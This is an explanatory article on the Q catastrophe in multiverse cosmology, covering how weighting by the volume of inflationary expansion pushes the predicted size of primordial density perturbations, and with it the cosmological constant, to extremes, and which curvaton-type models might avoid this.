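# The Q catastrophe: why volume weighting in a multiverse predicts extreme density perturbations

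## Predicting the cosmological constant when the density perturbations also vary

The Q catastrophe is a problem for theories in which the constants of nature differ from one region of the universe to another. Such theories offer an explanation for why the cosmological constant Λ, the energy density of empty space, is extremely small but not zero. Galaxies don't form in regions with a large Λ, so those regions contain no observers to measure it. In 2005 two groups extended this reasoning to a second number, Q, the typical fractional size of the density perturbations from which galaxies grew. They found that in simple models almost every observer should measure a Q far from the observed value of about $10^{-5}$.

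### Inflation, Q and the landscape

Inflation is a period of accelerating expansion in the very early universe, driven by the potential energy of a field called the inflaton. During the last stage, slow roll, the inflaton moves steadily down its potential, and when it nears the bottom its energy turns into hot matter and radiation. Quantum fluctuations of the inflaton make this happen slightly earlier in some places than in others, which leaves small differences in the density of matter, called density perturbations. Q is the size of these perturbations when they enter the horizon, the distance light has had time to cross. Gravity then amplifies them, as dense patches draw in surrounding matter until they collapse into galaxies.

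Λ counteracts this. When a box of space doubles in volume, the density of ordinary matter inside it halves, but the density of vacuum energy stays the same (Janssen 2026, *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*). Vacuum energy also has repulsive gravity. In general relativity, the pull of a substance depends on its density plus three times its pressure. The vacuum's pressure is equal and opposite to its density, so the sum is negative. Supernova observations in 1997 and 1998 showed that the cosmic expansion is accelerating, which implies a Λ of about 2.3 times today's average matter density. The usual estimate from particle physics, which adds up the energies of quantum fluctuations down to the Planck length (the scale where quantum gravity becomes important), is some 120 orders of magnitude too large.

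String theory appears to have an enormous number of possible vacuum states, perhaps $10^{1000}$, called the landscape. Each has its own particle masses, forces and Λ. Inflation could produce regions in all of these vacua, because in most models it never ends everywhere at once. It stops at random times in different places, while the space between them keeps inflating and makes room for more such regions, called pocket universes. A parameter scans if it takes different values in different regions. None of this has been confirmed experimentally, but the argument below assumes it.

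### Counting observers

To get a prediction out of such a multiverse, one has to say how often each value of a parameter turns up among observers. Feldstein, Hall and Watari, in *Density Perturbations and the Cosmological Constant from Inflationary Landscapes* (2005), write the probability as a product of three factors:

$$P(\xi) \;\propto\; \mathcal{I} \times \mathcal{V} \times \mathcal{A}$$

Here ξ stands for all the parameters that scan, and all three factors depend on it. The initial distribution $\mathcal{I}$ is the share of space that has the values ξ when slow roll begins. It reflects how many vacua have those values and how readily the universe reaches them. The volume factor $\mathcal{V} = e^{3N_e}$ is the growth in volume during slow roll, where the number of e-folds, $N_e$, is how many times lengths grow by a factor of e. The anthropic factor $\mathcal{A}$ is the number of observers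 that each unit of volume goes on to produce. Many papers call the product of the first two factors the prior.

The rule yields a prediction only if we also assume that we are typical observers, as if drawn at random from all observers. Vilenkin named this assumption the principle of mediocrity. In *Anthropic predictions* (2004), he uses it to predict that we should find ourselves within the central 95% of the distribution, so a measurement outside that range counts as evidence against the theory. He distinguishes this prediction from a claim people often confuse with it, that we find ourselves where observers can exist, which is trivially true and predicts nothing. A serious difficulty is that an eternally inflating universe contains infinitely many observers of every kind, so the fractions have no meaning until one adopts a measure, a rule for comparing infinities.

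### Weinberg's bound and the distribution below it

Steven Weinberg applied anthropic reasoning to Λ in 1987, more than a decade before anyone had measured it. Matter thins out as the universe expands but vacuum energy does not, so a positive Λ eventually dominates. The expansion then accelerates and density perturbations practically stop growing. If no galaxies have formed by that time, none ever will. Galaxies already existed at redshift 4.5, when the universe was 5.5 times smaller in linear size and matter was about 170 times denser than now. A vacuum density of 170 times the present matter density would therefore have begun to dominate around then. Weinberg's more careful calculation raised this rough limit to about 500 times the present matter density. The limit on a negative Λ is tighter, because a negative Λ makes the universe recollapse. If life needs roughly the present age of the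 universe to develop, Λ cannot lie much below minus the present matter density.

A bound of 500 is a great improvement on $10^{120}$, but it is still a couple of hundred times the observed value. Most of this gap closes because a region right at the bound forms hardly any galaxies. Most galaxies, and so presumably most observers, are in regions where Λ began to dominate only after much of the matter had clustered. Values of Λ much smaller than in these regions are rare because they occupy only a narrow interval next to zero. A typical galaxy should therefore be in a region where Λ begins to dominate at about the time galaxies form. This also explains why we live when the densities of matter and vacuum energy are nearly equal.

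Turning this into a distribution requires two assumptions. The first is that the prior on Λ is flat. Galaxies form in only a tiny fraction of the range of Λ that particle physics allows, between $10^{-60}$ and $10^{-120}$ of it, and any smooth function is nearly constant over such a small interval. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) still uses a flat prior for this reason, since zero "is not special from a microscopic perspective". The second assumption is that the number of observers is proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in giant galaxies like the Milky Way, of about $10^{12}$ solar masses or more. Λ has no direct effect on chemistry or biology, so the other factors that affect life should cancel out.

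The rest is a standard calculation. In a simple model of a collapsing sphere, which Garriga and Vilenkin, in *On likely values of the cosmological constant* (1999), use, a patch eventually collapses if its early density excess is larger than $1.13\,(\Lambda/\rho_m)^{1/3}$, where $\rho_m$ is the matter density at that time. The excesses follow a bell curve whose width is $\sigma_G$, the density contrast on the scale of galaxies. The fraction of matter above the threshold is then $\mathrm{erfc}(0.8\,y^{1/3})$, where erfc is the function that measures the tails of a bell curve and

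$$y = \frac{\Lambda}{\rho_m \sigma_G^3}$$

It does not matter at what time one evaluates y, as long as matter still dominates. Lengths grow with the expansion, $\rho_m$ falls as their cube, and $\sigma_G$ grows in proportion to them, so the product $\rho_m\sigma_G^3$ stays fixed. With $\rho_m$ and $\sigma_G$ the same everywhere, a flat prior on Λ is a flat prior on y, and the distribution is

$$dP(y) \propto \mathrm{erfc}(0.8\,y^{1/3})\,dy = \mathrm{erfc}(0.8\,y^{1/3})\,y\,d(\ln y)$$

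The probability density per logarithmic interval of y has a broad peak near y = 2.5. Excluding 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves the range 0.043 < y < 16, which Garriga and Vilenkin give as their 95% confidence prediction in *Anthropic prediction for Λ and the Q catastrophe* (2005).

The observed value falls inside the range, though towards its lower end. Vilenkin puts the median Λ at about 20 times the measured value, and a detailed calculation by Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg gave a chance of roughly 5 to 12% of a value as small as ours. The agreement is modest by the usual standards of physics, but it looks much better given that the starting discrepancy was 120 orders of magnitude and that most particle physicists had expected Λ to be exactly zero.

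Both assumptions have weaknesses, which physicists who used them have pointed out. Garriga and Vilenkin showed in 1999 that if a slowly changing field acts as Λ, the prior can vary even across the small anthropic range, for example when the field's potential has ripples. In the string landscape, vacua with nearly equal Λ need not be neighbours, and inflation may produce them in very different amounts. As for the galaxies, small ones formed much earlier than large ones, and if observers were as common in small galaxies as in large ones, the predicted Λ would be far larger than the one we see. Vilenkin therefore predicted that intelligent life must somehow require the conditions of giant galaxies that finished forming late.

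### Where the prediction stands now

Simulations of galaxy formation have since made the agreement worse. In *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant*, Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018) ran the EAGLE code, which follows gas, stars and black holes in a large volume of space, with Λ set to values from zero to 300 times the observed one. They found that star formation in our universe peaked about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, before Λ had much influence. A tenfold increase in Λ therefore makes little difference to the total number of stars, which drops noticeably only above about 30 times the observed value. If every unit of mass is equally likely to have any Λ in the simulated range, the predicted median is 60 times the observed value, and the chance of a value as low as ours is 2%. Raising the upper limit of the range raises the median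 further. Other measures gave different results.

Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, used an analytic model that extends much further, to $10^5$ times the observed Λ and into the distant future. In this model, the share of ordinary matter that ever turns into stars is highest, about 27%, when Λ is between 0.01 and 1 times the observed value. The share declines slowly at larger Λ and drops below 5% only beyond 100 times the observed value. If the number of observers is proportional to this share and the prior on Λ is flat, the median Λ is 539 times the observed value, and the chance of a value no larger than ours is 0.5%. They left out negative values of Λ.

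Some of the decline from 5 or 10% to 0.5% probably comes from a change in what is counted. The newer work counts stars wherever they form, while the older calculation counted only giant galaxies, so anyone who finds Vilenkin's requirement plausible can reverse part of the decline. But the prediction now depends on that requirement as an extra condition, and it has little independent support. Sorini and colleagues conclude that either the anthropic approach fails or other parameters must vary besides Λ.

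The work on Q assumes that Λ is a true constant, but it may not be. Vilenkin expected dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, to behave like a true constant to high accuracy in generic anthropic models. In 2024 and 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a large survey of galaxy positions, reported hints, in combination with other data, that dark energy weakens with time, though the evidence fell short of a discovery. *Why w ≠ -1?* (2025) works out the anthropic argument for one model of this sort, in which Λ is negative and a very light field, an axion, supplies the present acceleration. All the universes in that model recollapse, and it is unclear whether they should get the same weight as universes where galaxies last indefinitely. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (2026) considers only whether intelligent life can exist in a given universe of this model,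 which avoids counting observers.

### How far Q could vary

Tegmark and Rees (1997), in *Why is the CMB fluctuation level $10^{-5}$?*, calculated that life can exist if Q is between about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and nearly all later papers adopt this range.

Cooling sets the lower limit on Q. A gas cloud has to radiate away its heat before it can contract and break up into stars. With a smaller Q, clumps of matter collapse later, when the universe is less dense. Their density scales as $Q^3$, so a universe with Q ten times smaller than ours would have clumps a thousand times less dense. The clumps would also be cooler, and hydrogen gas below about 10,000 degrees has almost no free electrons left to carry off energy by exciting atoms. Below $Q \sim 10^{-6}$, clumps of any mass cool too slowly, and pressure stops the gas from contracting. If a few stars did form, the first supernova might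 blow the remaining gas out of such a weakly bound clump, together with the heavy elements that planets need.

Above $Q \sim 10^{-4}$, galaxies form early and are dense. The cosmic background radiation is still hot enough then to cool gas clouds of any size, so the first galaxies could have masses of $10^{16}$ Suns. Their stars move fast and often pass one another. At $Q = 10^{-4}$, encounters abrupt enough to disturb a planet's orbit would happen roughly every 100,000 years, far too often for life to evolve over geological time. At $Q$ of around $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$, much of the matter would fall straight into supermassive black holes.

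Tegmark and Rees thought the upper edge was less certain than the lower one, since not every stellar encounter ruins a planet. They also conjectured that the number of observers might peak near $10^{-5}$, which would make our Q the expected one. Feldstein and colleagues assume that the anthropic factor changes only mildly between the edges, so the prior determines where in the window most observers are.

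### Letting Q and Λ vary together

Tegmark and Rees had also noticed a gap in Weinberg's argument, which does not exclude a universe where Q and Λ are both much larger than in ours. The first structures form after the universe has expanded by a factor proportional to 1/Q since matter began to dominate, and the matter density at that time is proportional to $Q^3$. The largest Λ that still permits galaxies is therefore also proportional to $Q^3$. If Q were $10^{-3}$, Λ could be a million times larger than the observational limits. Galaxies would form soon after the first atoms, and by the universe's present age ours would be the only one still in view.

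In *Is There A String Theory Landscape?* (2003), Banks, Dine and Gorbatov made this an objection to the whole programme. They argued that if a theory allows Λ to vary, it is hard to see why Q and the density of dark matter should stay fixed. The allowed region then widens towards large values of all three, so a uniform distribution over it puts most observers there. They added that the upper limit on Q helps less than it seems to, because Tegmark and Rees calculated it for Λ = 0 and it should rise with Λ.

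A year later Graesser, Hsu and colleagues quantified the objection in *Anthropic Distribution for Cosmological Constant and Primordial Density Perturbations*. They took simple inflaton potentials of the form $\lambda\phi^{2p}$, where φ is the inflaton, p a whole number and λ the coupling, which fixes the height of the potential. In such models Q is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The observed Q requires a λ of about $10^{-14}$ in typical cases, and the anthropic window runs only from about $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-12}$. They argued, as had been done for Λ, that the prior on λ should be flat over such a small interval, which makes the prior on Q proportional to Q. In case λ = 0 is a special point, they also tried a prior proportional to $Q^{-0.9}$, which favours small Q almost as strongly as possible while keeping the total probability finite.

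| Prior on Q | Allowed range of Q | Chance of Λ no larger than observed | Chance of Q no larger than observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q fixed at observed value | none | 5 to 10% | – |
| ∝ $Q^{-0.9}$ | within a factor of 10 | 0.1 to 0.3% | 0.08% |
| ∝ $Q^{-0.9}$ | within a factor of 15 | 0.04 to 0.1% | 0.02% |
| ∝ Q | within a factor of 10 | 0.05 to 0.1% | 0.001% |
| ∝ Q | within a factor of 15 | 0.01 to 0.04% | 0.0001% |

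The third column gives one figure for each of two guesses at the smallest structure that life needs. On either guess, letting Q vary by a factor of ten worsens the prediction for Λ by between one and two orders of magnitude, and the results in the last column are worse still.

Garriga and Vilenkin answered that the successful prediction was never really about Λ alone. Take the joint distribution of Λ and $\sigma_G$, with a prior that is flat in Λ:

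$$dP(\Lambda,\sigma_G) \propto P_{prior}(\sigma_G)\;\mathrm{erfc}(0.8\,y^{1/3})\;d\Lambda\,d\sigma_G$$

Now replace Λ by y. At fixed $\sigma_G$, the definition of y gives $d\Lambda = \rho_m\sigma_G^3\,dy$, so

$$dP \;\propto\; \left[\mathrm{erfc}(0.8\,y^{1/3})\,dy\right] \times \left[P_{prior}(\sigma_G)\,\sigma_G^3\,d\sigma_G\right]$$

The distribution splits into a part that contains only $\sigma_G$ and a part that contains only y, and the y part is the same as for fixed Q. The prediction 0.043 < y < 16 and its agreement with observation therefore hold for any prior on Q. The theory predicts a relation between Λ and the size of the perturbations.

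This is correct as mathematics, and Graesser and colleagues had already accepted it in their paper, crediting Garriga and Vilenkin for the explanation. They replied that explaining the ratio does not explain why Λ and Q are both so small. The two sides disagree mainly about what the original success was. If it was showing that anthropic reasoning could produce a vacuum density near $10^{-120}$ in natural units, given the galaxies we see, then it survives, but anyone who wanted the value of Λ from first principles has to predict Q as well. The clean separation of y and Q also depends on the upper edge of the Q window being the same for every Λ, and Banks and colleagues argued that it moves up with Λ.

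The part of the distribution that the reply sets aside is the one for Q. Since $\sigma_G$ is proportional to Q, it reads $dP(Q) \propto Q^3 P_{prior}(Q)\,dQ$. The factor $Q^3$ is simply the extra room for Λ that larger perturbations make. With a flat prior on the coupling, λ is proportional to $Q^2$, so $d\lambda \propto Q\,dQ$, and

$$dP(Q) \propto Q^4\,dQ$$

The probability per logarithmic interval rises as $Q^5$. If the anthropic window ends at $10^{-4}$, a value near that edge is $10^5$ times more probable than one near the observed $10^{-5}$. The table lists the inverse of this ratio as 0.001%. Garriga and Vilenkin called this preference for large $Q$ the large-Q catastrophe. Moving the edge changes the ratio, but with this distribution an observer should still expect to live close to the upper limit.

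However, they did not believe the flat prior on λ. A small Λ does not affect inflation, so Λ = 0 is not a special value and the prior can be smooth there. But the coupling λ shapes the inflaton's potential, and a smaller λ gives more inflationary expansion. This makes λ = 0 special, and the calculation must now include the volume factor, which cancelled out when only Λ varied.

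## How inflationary expansion pushes Q to extremes

An advantage of the volume factor $e^{3N_e}$ is that it favors the very flat potentials that slow roll requires. These are probably rare in the landscape, but they inflate for longer, and the exponentially larger volume more than makes up for their rarity. *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, which applied the principle of mediocrity to inflation in 1995, concluded that "flat is natural". But the factor is a problem because it is so sensitive to the length of inflation. Our region went through at least 60 e-folds or so, and one with just 10% more would have $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, times the volume. Regions that inflate slightly longer therefore dominate the count, and in simple models the parameter that sets the length of inflation also sets Q.

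### A quadratic potential

Feldstein and colleagues start with the potential $V = m^2\phi^2$, where φ is the inflaton and its mass m varies across the multiverse. The natural unit for both φ and m is the Planck mass $M_{pl}$, the mass scale of gravity.

The amount of expansion depends on how far up the potential the field starts. On a flatter slope the field rolls more slowly, so each step in φ gives more e-folds, in proportion to $V/V'$, where $V'$ is the slope. Adding up the steps from a starting value $\phi_i$ gives

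$$N_e = \frac{1}{M_{pl}^2}\int \frac{V}{V'}\,d\phi \;\sim\; \frac{\phi_i^2}{M_{pl}^2}$$

The mass has dropped out. It does appear in the density perturbations, whose size is

$$Q \sim \frac{V^{3/2}}{M_{pl}^3\,V'} \sim \frac{m\,\phi^2}{M_{pl}^3}$$

Here φ is the field value when the perturbations on the scale of interest formed. On all the scales we can observe, they formed near the end of inflation, when φ was within a modest factor of $M_{pl}$. So Q is roughly $m/M_{pl}$, and the observed Q requires $m$ to be about $10^{-5} M_{pl}$.

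So far $N_e$ depends only on $\phi_i$ and Q only on m. The two are connected because m limits how large $\phi_i$ can be. In the time 1/H, where H is the expansion rate, the field rolls down by about $V'/H^2$ and also makes a random quantum jump of about H. High on the potential the jumps are larger than the roll, and the field wanders instead of descending. This is eternal inflation, and its effects belong to the initial distribution. Slow roll begins where the two are equal, at $H^3 \sim V'$. With $H \sim m\phi/M_{pl}$, this gives

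$$\phi_{max}^2 \sim \frac{M_{pl}^3}{m}, \qquad N_{max} \sim \frac{\phi_{max}^2}{M_{pl}^2} \sim \frac{M_{pl}}{m} \sim \frac{1}{Q}$$

A lighter inflaton can start higher and expand its region for longer, and it also makes weaker perturbations. For the observed Q, slow roll can begin at about 300 Planck masses and last for 100,000 e-folds. For a Q of $10^{-6}$ the figures are 1,000 Planck masses and a million e-folds. Unless the initial distribution strongly disfavours them, the highest starting points contribute nearly all the volume, so the volume factor becomes, without its numerical coefficients,

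$$\mathcal{V}(Q) \propto e^{1/Q}$$

This is $e^{100{,}000}$ at the observed Q and $e^{1{,}000{,}000}$ at the lower edge of the anthropic window. Feldstein and colleagues conclude that the share of observers in the window who measure a Q above $10^{-5}$ is about $e^{-10^6}$, a decimal that begins with roughly 400,000 zeros.

Linde and Mukhanov (2005), in *The Curvaton Web*, derive the same dependence and an even steeper one. If slow roll starts where the energy density reaches the Planck scale, and one ignores the quantum jumps, the volume grows by a factor of $\exp(3M_{pl}^2/2m^2)$, with $1/Q^2$ in the exponent instead of $1/Q$. Sloan and Silk (2015), in *Volume Weighting the Measure of the Universe from Classical Slow-Roll Expansion*, put the factor for a realistic inflaton mass at $\exp(10^{13})$. They also point out that data from the Planck satellite disfavour single-field models with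 power-law potentials, so our own region probably had some other potential. But if the landscape contains quadratic regions anywhere, their enormous volumes still count.

### Other powers, and the entropy factor

Garriga and Vilenkin treat the general case $V = \lambda\phi^n$, assuming that all pocket universes are of one kind. In Planck units, slow roll begins at $\phi_q \sim \lambda^{-1/(n+2)}$ and the volume grows as the exponential of $\phi_q^2$. Since Q is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda}$, the prior is

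$$P_{prior}(Q) \propto \exp\left(C'\,Q^{-4/(n+2)}\right)$$

where C′ is a constant of order one. For n = 2 the power of Q is −1, in agreement with Feldstein and colleagues. Higher powers of φ weaken the dependence, as this table for C′ = 1 shows.

| Potential | Exponent | At Q = $10^{-5}$ | At Q = $10^{-6}$ | Advantage of the smaller Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi^2$ | $Q^{-1}$ | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | $e^{900{,}000}$ |
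| $\phi^4$ | $Q^{-2/3}$ | 2,150 | 10,000 | $e^{7{,}800}$ |
| $\phi^{10}$ | $Q^{-1/3}$ | 46 | 100 | $e^{54}$ |

The exact exponents are not reliable. For n = 4, the exponent can also be estimated from the coupling as $\lambda^{-1/3}$, again with a coefficient of one. The coupling is about $10^{-14}$ for the observed Q and $10^{-16}$ at the lower edge of the window, which gives exponents of 46,000 and 215,000, so the smaller Q is favored by a factor of $e^{169{,}000}$. The two estimates differ because Q is really about $100\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the factor of 100 ends up in the exponent. Even the smallest advantage in the table, $e^{54}$, is about $10^{23}$, whereas a flat prior on λ favors a Q of $10^{-4}$ over $10^{-5}$ by a factor of only $10^5$. The volume factor therefore replaces the large-Q catastrophe with a far worse small-Q catastrophe.

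The volume factor might not be the whole prior, because regions with different λ could take up different shares of space when slow roll begins. Garriga and Vilenkin use the conjecture that this share is proportional to $e^S$, where $S = \pi/H^2$ is the entropy of an inflating space with expansion rate H. The reasoning is that the quantum jumps explore all possible states equally, and $e^S$ is the number of states. The conjecture holds in some specific models, though nobody knew exactly when it applies.

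For power-law potentials, the entropy has little effect. At the start of slow roll, H is about $1/\phi_q$, so S is about $\phi_q^2$, the same quantity that appears in the exponent of the volume factor. Multiplying the two factors changes the coefficient C′ but not the power of Q. Both exponents are positive, so the entropy factor somewhat strengthens the preference for small Q.

### Hybrid inflation and large Q

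A potential need not fall to zero where the inflaton stops rolling. In hybrid inflation it contains a constant term,

$$V = M^4 + m^2\phi^2$$

and the constant supplies nearly all the energy until a second field releases it and ends inflation. The inflaton can now stay below the Planck mass. If it rolls from $\phi_i$ to $\phi_f$, the same two formulas give

$$N_e \sim \frac{M^4}{m^2 M_{pl}^2}\ln\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_f}, \qquad Q \sim \frac{M^6}{M_{pl}^3\,m^2\,\phi_f}$$

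In hybrid inflation, the number of e-folds and Q are both proportional to $1/m^2$, so more expansion comes with larger perturbations. Q depends on $V^{3/2}/V'$, and reducing m lowers the slope $V'$ while the energy stays at $M^4$, so Q rises. With a purely quadratic potential, reducing m also lowers the energy, and Q falls because $V^{3/2}$ decreases faster than $V'$.

M, m, $\phi_i$ and $\phi_f$ can all vary, so many combinations give the same Q. To find the one with the most expansion, solve the second formula for $m^2$ and insert the result in the first:

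$$N_e \sim \frac{Q\,M_{pl}\,\phi_f}{M^2}\ln\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_f}$$

This is largest when $\phi_i$ is as large as allowed, about $M_{pl}$, when $\phi_f$ is $M_{pl}/e$, and when M takes its minimum value $M_{min}$. That minimum exists because the universe has to become hot enough after inflation. Up to a factor of order one, the result is

$$\mathcal{V}(Q) \propto \exp\left(\frac{3M_{pl}^2}{M_{min}^2}\,Q\right)$$

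If $M_{min}$ is $10^{-5}M_{pl}$, the exponent is 300,000 at the observed Q and 3 million at the upper edge of the window. A smaller $M_{min}$ raises both. The share of observers who see a Q near ours is again negligible, but this time most observers see a larger Q.

Linde and Mukhanov get the same reversal when they add a constant to a quadratic potential and still let the inflaton start far above the Planck mass. They take this as a reason for doubt, because the early and late parts of a potential need not depend on the same parameter.

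### Beyond the anthropic window

One might expect observers to collect at whichever edge of the window the volume factor favours. That would be bad enough, because the observed Q lies a factor of ten from either edge, but the edges don't hold. The parameters of a region fix only the typical size of its density perturbations. Individual perturbations follow a bell curve, and now and then one is much larger than usual. Where Q is below $10^{-6}$, the chance that a given perturbation still reaches the $10^{-6}$ that a galaxy needs is roughly $e^{-(10^{-6}/Q)^2}$. With a quadratic potential and a flat initial distribution,

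$$P(Q) \propto e^{1/Q}\,e^{-(10^{-6}/Q)^2}$$

With $x = 1/Q$, the exponent is $x - 10^{-12}x^2$, which is largest at $x = 5\times10^{11}$, or $Q = 2\times10^{-12}$. There the volume factor is $e^{5\times10^{11}}$ and the penalty for rare galaxies is $e^{-2.5\times10^{11}}$. The net gain is $e^{2.5\times10^{11}}$, far larger than the $e^{10^6}$ at the edge of the window.

A typical observer would then live in a galaxy that grew from a perturbation 500,000 times the usual size for its region. The surrounding matter would be almost perfectly smooth, and the nearest other galaxy would be too distant to see. But we see galaxies in every direction, and they grew from ordinary perturbations of about $10^{-5}$.

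This calculation requires only one large perturbation, but a habitable galaxy may need more, for instance to form smaller structures inside it. If it needs $k$ independent perturbations, the penalty is $e^{-k(10^{-6}/Q)^2}$ and the peak moves to $Q = 2k\times10^{-12}$. A thousand perturbations would raise the peak to $2\times10^{-9}$, still far below the window, and half a million would be needed to raise it to $10^{-6}$.

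Volume weighting can also overwhelm the upper limit on Q. At the rate of stellar encounters that Tegmark and Rees calculated for a Q of $10^{-4}$, one every 100,000 years, a planet would have a chance of about $e^{-50{,}000}$ of escaping them all for 5 billion years. But in the hybrid example, raising Q from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ multiplies the volume by $e^{2{,}700{,}000}$, so the few planets in such regions that escaped would hold almost all the observers.

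Hall, Watari and Yanagida, in *Taming the Runaway Problem of Inflationary Landscapes*, show that this is generally to be expected. If the volume factor is roughly $e^{N_e}$ and the anthropic factor is $e^{-F}$, where $N_e$ and $F$ both vary as powers of the scanning parameter, their product peaks where $N_e$ and $F$ are about equal. A universe like ours needs enough inflation that $N_e$ is large, so $F$ must be large too, and the anthropic factor at the peak is at most about $e^{-100}$. Most observers therefore live in regions where observers are extremely rare. Hall and colleagues remark that this might answer Fermi's question of why we have not met other intelligent life.

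This is called the inflation runaway problem because the volume factor favors an ever lighter inflaton. Even if some other mechanism fixes Q at a moderate value, this drift can still leave a region too cold after inflation, or with too little ordinary matter. If the anthropic factor fell only as a power of the parameter, it could not stop the drift, and the probability would grow without limit unless the landscape ran out of vacua or the initial distribution opposed the trend.

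### What happens to Λ

The separation of y from Q holds for any prior on Q, including exponential ones, so the predicted range of $y \propto \Lambda/Q^3$ stays the same and the typical Λ scales as $Q^3$. At the observed Q, the median Λ in Vilenkin's calculation is about 20 times the measured value. At $Q = 10^{-6}$ it would be a fiftieth of the measured value, and at $Q = 10^{-4}$ 20,000 times the measured value. In either case the theory predicts the right relation between Λ and Q but the wrong value for each.

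Larger values of Q allow a wider range of Λ, which caused the original large-Q catastrophe, but this effect is too weak to rescue the quadratic model. Between the two edges of the window, it favours large Q by a factor of $10^6$, while the volume factor favours small Q by about $e^{10^6}$.

Below the window, the cubic scaling should stop. Separating y and Q means counting all large clumps of matter equally, but gas cools only in clumps that grew from perturbations of about $10^{-6}$ or more. Such a clump can withstand about the same Λ whether the typical perturbation around it is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-12}$. The typical Λ would therefore level off near its value at the lower edge of the window.

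### How general the result is

Two examples with opposite outcomes could be a coincidence. Feldstein and colleagues therefore give an argument that doesn't depend on the form of the potential. The scanning parameters ξ now include the starting value of the field. Many choices of ξ lead to the same Q, but their volumes differ exponentially, so one choice, $\xi^*(Q)$, contributes far more than all the others together. The relative probability of two values of Q is then approximately

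$$\frac{P(Q_1)}{P(Q_2)} \approx \frac{\mathcal{I}(\xi^*(Q_1))}{\mathcal{I}(\xi^*(Q_2))}\times\frac{\mathcal{V}(\xi^*(Q_1))}{\mathcal{V}(\xi^*(Q_2))}\times\frac{\mathcal{A}(\xi^*(Q_1))}{\mathcal{A}(\xi^*(Q_2))}$$

Inside the window, the anthropic factor $\mathcal{A}$ changes little, while the volume factor $\mathcal{V}$ changes exponentially. Whether $\mathcal{V}$ rises or falls with Q depends on the model, but a Q in the middle of the window is improbable either way. The same should hold if the perturbations come from a second light field, provided that the expansion rate during inflation still varies across the multiverse.

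The argument assumes that the initial distribution $\mathcal{I}$ does not cancel the exponential in $\mathcal{V}$. It holds even if $\mathcal{I}$ is steep, unless the dependence of $\mathcal{I}$ on Q happens to be just the opposite of the volume factor's. Feldstein and colleagues consider this very unlikely because the initial distribution arises before slow roll and the volume factor during it, from different physics. Hall and colleagues make the same assumption, and they also want to keep the volume factor because it explains the flat potential.

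This is plausible, but it's an argument from ignorance about $\mathcal{I}$, and different origins don't guarantee independence. Garriga and Vilenkin's entropy factor, for example, is part of the initial distribution, but it depends on Q in the same way as the volume factor because both depend on conditions at the start of slow roll, so the two reinforce each other. Another contribution with a negative exponent of similar size could weaken the result, although nobody had derived one. The argument also treats the parameters as continuous. If only a handful of habitable vacua exist, the most heavily weighted one could have almost any Q.

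### The strength of gravity

The same reasoning applies to any parameter that affects the length of inflation. Graesser and Salem apply it to the Planck mass in *The scale of gravity and the cosmological constant within a landscape*, holding particle masses and non-gravitational forces fixed. A larger Planck mass means weaker gravity.

The calculated range of Planck masses that could allow life is 0.1 to 1.5 times ours, assuming a quadratic inflaton potential, dark matter made of weakly interacting massive particles, and ordinary matter that originates in the decay of heavy neutrinos. A much smaller Planck mass makes gravity so strong that stars are small and burn out within a few billion years. With weaker gravity, galaxies form later, and Λ stops their growth.

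How the number of e-folds, $N_e$, depends on the Planck mass varies with where inflation starts. If it starts where the quantum jumps give way to slow roll, $N_e$ is about $10^5$ times the ratio of the Planck mass to ours. If it starts at the Planck energy density, $N_e$ is about $10^{10}$ times the square of that ratio. Both cases favour weak gravity. If inflation instead starts at a fixed energy density unrelated to the Planck mass, $N_e$ falls as the Planck mass grows, which favours strong gravity. Even the first case, the mildest of the three, makes the upper edge of the window about $e^{150{,}000}$ times more probable than our value.

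To test how little inflation could produce this effect, Graesser and Salem used a hypothetical model in which the number of e-folds is proportional to the Planck mass and is only 60 at our value. They also applied the strictest version of the condition that galaxies form before Λ dominates. The probability of a Planck mass no larger than ours was about $10^{-53}$. The distribution peaked well outside the window, in much larger universes where nearly every galaxy grew from an exceptionally large fluctuation.

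The argument is in one respect stronger for the Planck mass than for Q, because the Planck mass is the same throughout inflation, while the potential can have a different shape near the end, when the observable perturbations form. Letting more parameters vary doesn't solve the problem, since it could move the most probable Planck mass closer to ours only by placing most observers in universes that differ from ours in other ways.

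The assumption about the initial distribution is weaker for the Planck mass than for Λ. An anthropic explanation of Λ requires densely spaced values over an enormous range, because the observed Λ is far from its natural size. Nobody knows the natural size of the Planck mass, so the landscape may contain only a narrow range of values, or a few widely separated ones. Our Planck mass could then be the largest available.

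## Models that separate Q from the amount of expansion

An exponential volume factor does not skew the prediction for Q if it is the same for every Q. Several physicists have therefore kept the volume weighting and looked for models in which the parameters that lengthen inflation do not also set the size of the perturbations.

### A second field as the source of the perturbations

One way to separate Q from the amount of expansion is to let something other than the inflaton produce the perturbations. In 1995 Vilenkin suggested topological defects such as cosmic strings, thin lines of trapped energy that could have formed as the early universe cooled. Their effect on matter doesn't depend on how long inflation lasted, but observations of the cosmic background radiation have since ruled them out as the main source of the perturbations.

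Garriga and Vilenkin turned instead to the curvaton, a light field χ that Linde and Mukhanov had proposed in the 1990s. During inflation the curvaton has too little energy to affect the expansion. Quantum jumps of about H, the expansion rate, carry it to different values in different regions and leave small variations within each region. After inflation, the energy density of radiation falls as the fourth power of the expansion, but that of the curvaton falls only as the third power. The curvaton therefore comes to dominate, and when it decays into radiation, its variations become density perturbations of size

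$$Q \sim \frac{\delta\chi}{\chi} \sim \frac{H}{\chi}$$

The observed Q requires a χ of about $10^5 H$. If the inflaton potential is the same everywhere, H is fixed and only χ varies. The jumps spread χ over a range of about $H^2/m_\chi$, where $m_\chi$ is the curvaton's mass, and all values well inside this range are equally likely. Since χ is proportional to 1/Q, a flat distribution of χ gives a prior of $dQ/Q^2$. Multiplying by $Q^3$, for the extra room that larger perturbations make for Λ, gives

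$$dP(Q) \propto Q\,dQ$$

The exponential is gone, but a Q near $10^{-4}$ is still 100 times more likely than one near $10^{-5}$, so the probability of a value as small as ours is about 1%. Garriga and Vilenkin call this probability uncomfortable but perhaps not unreasonably small.

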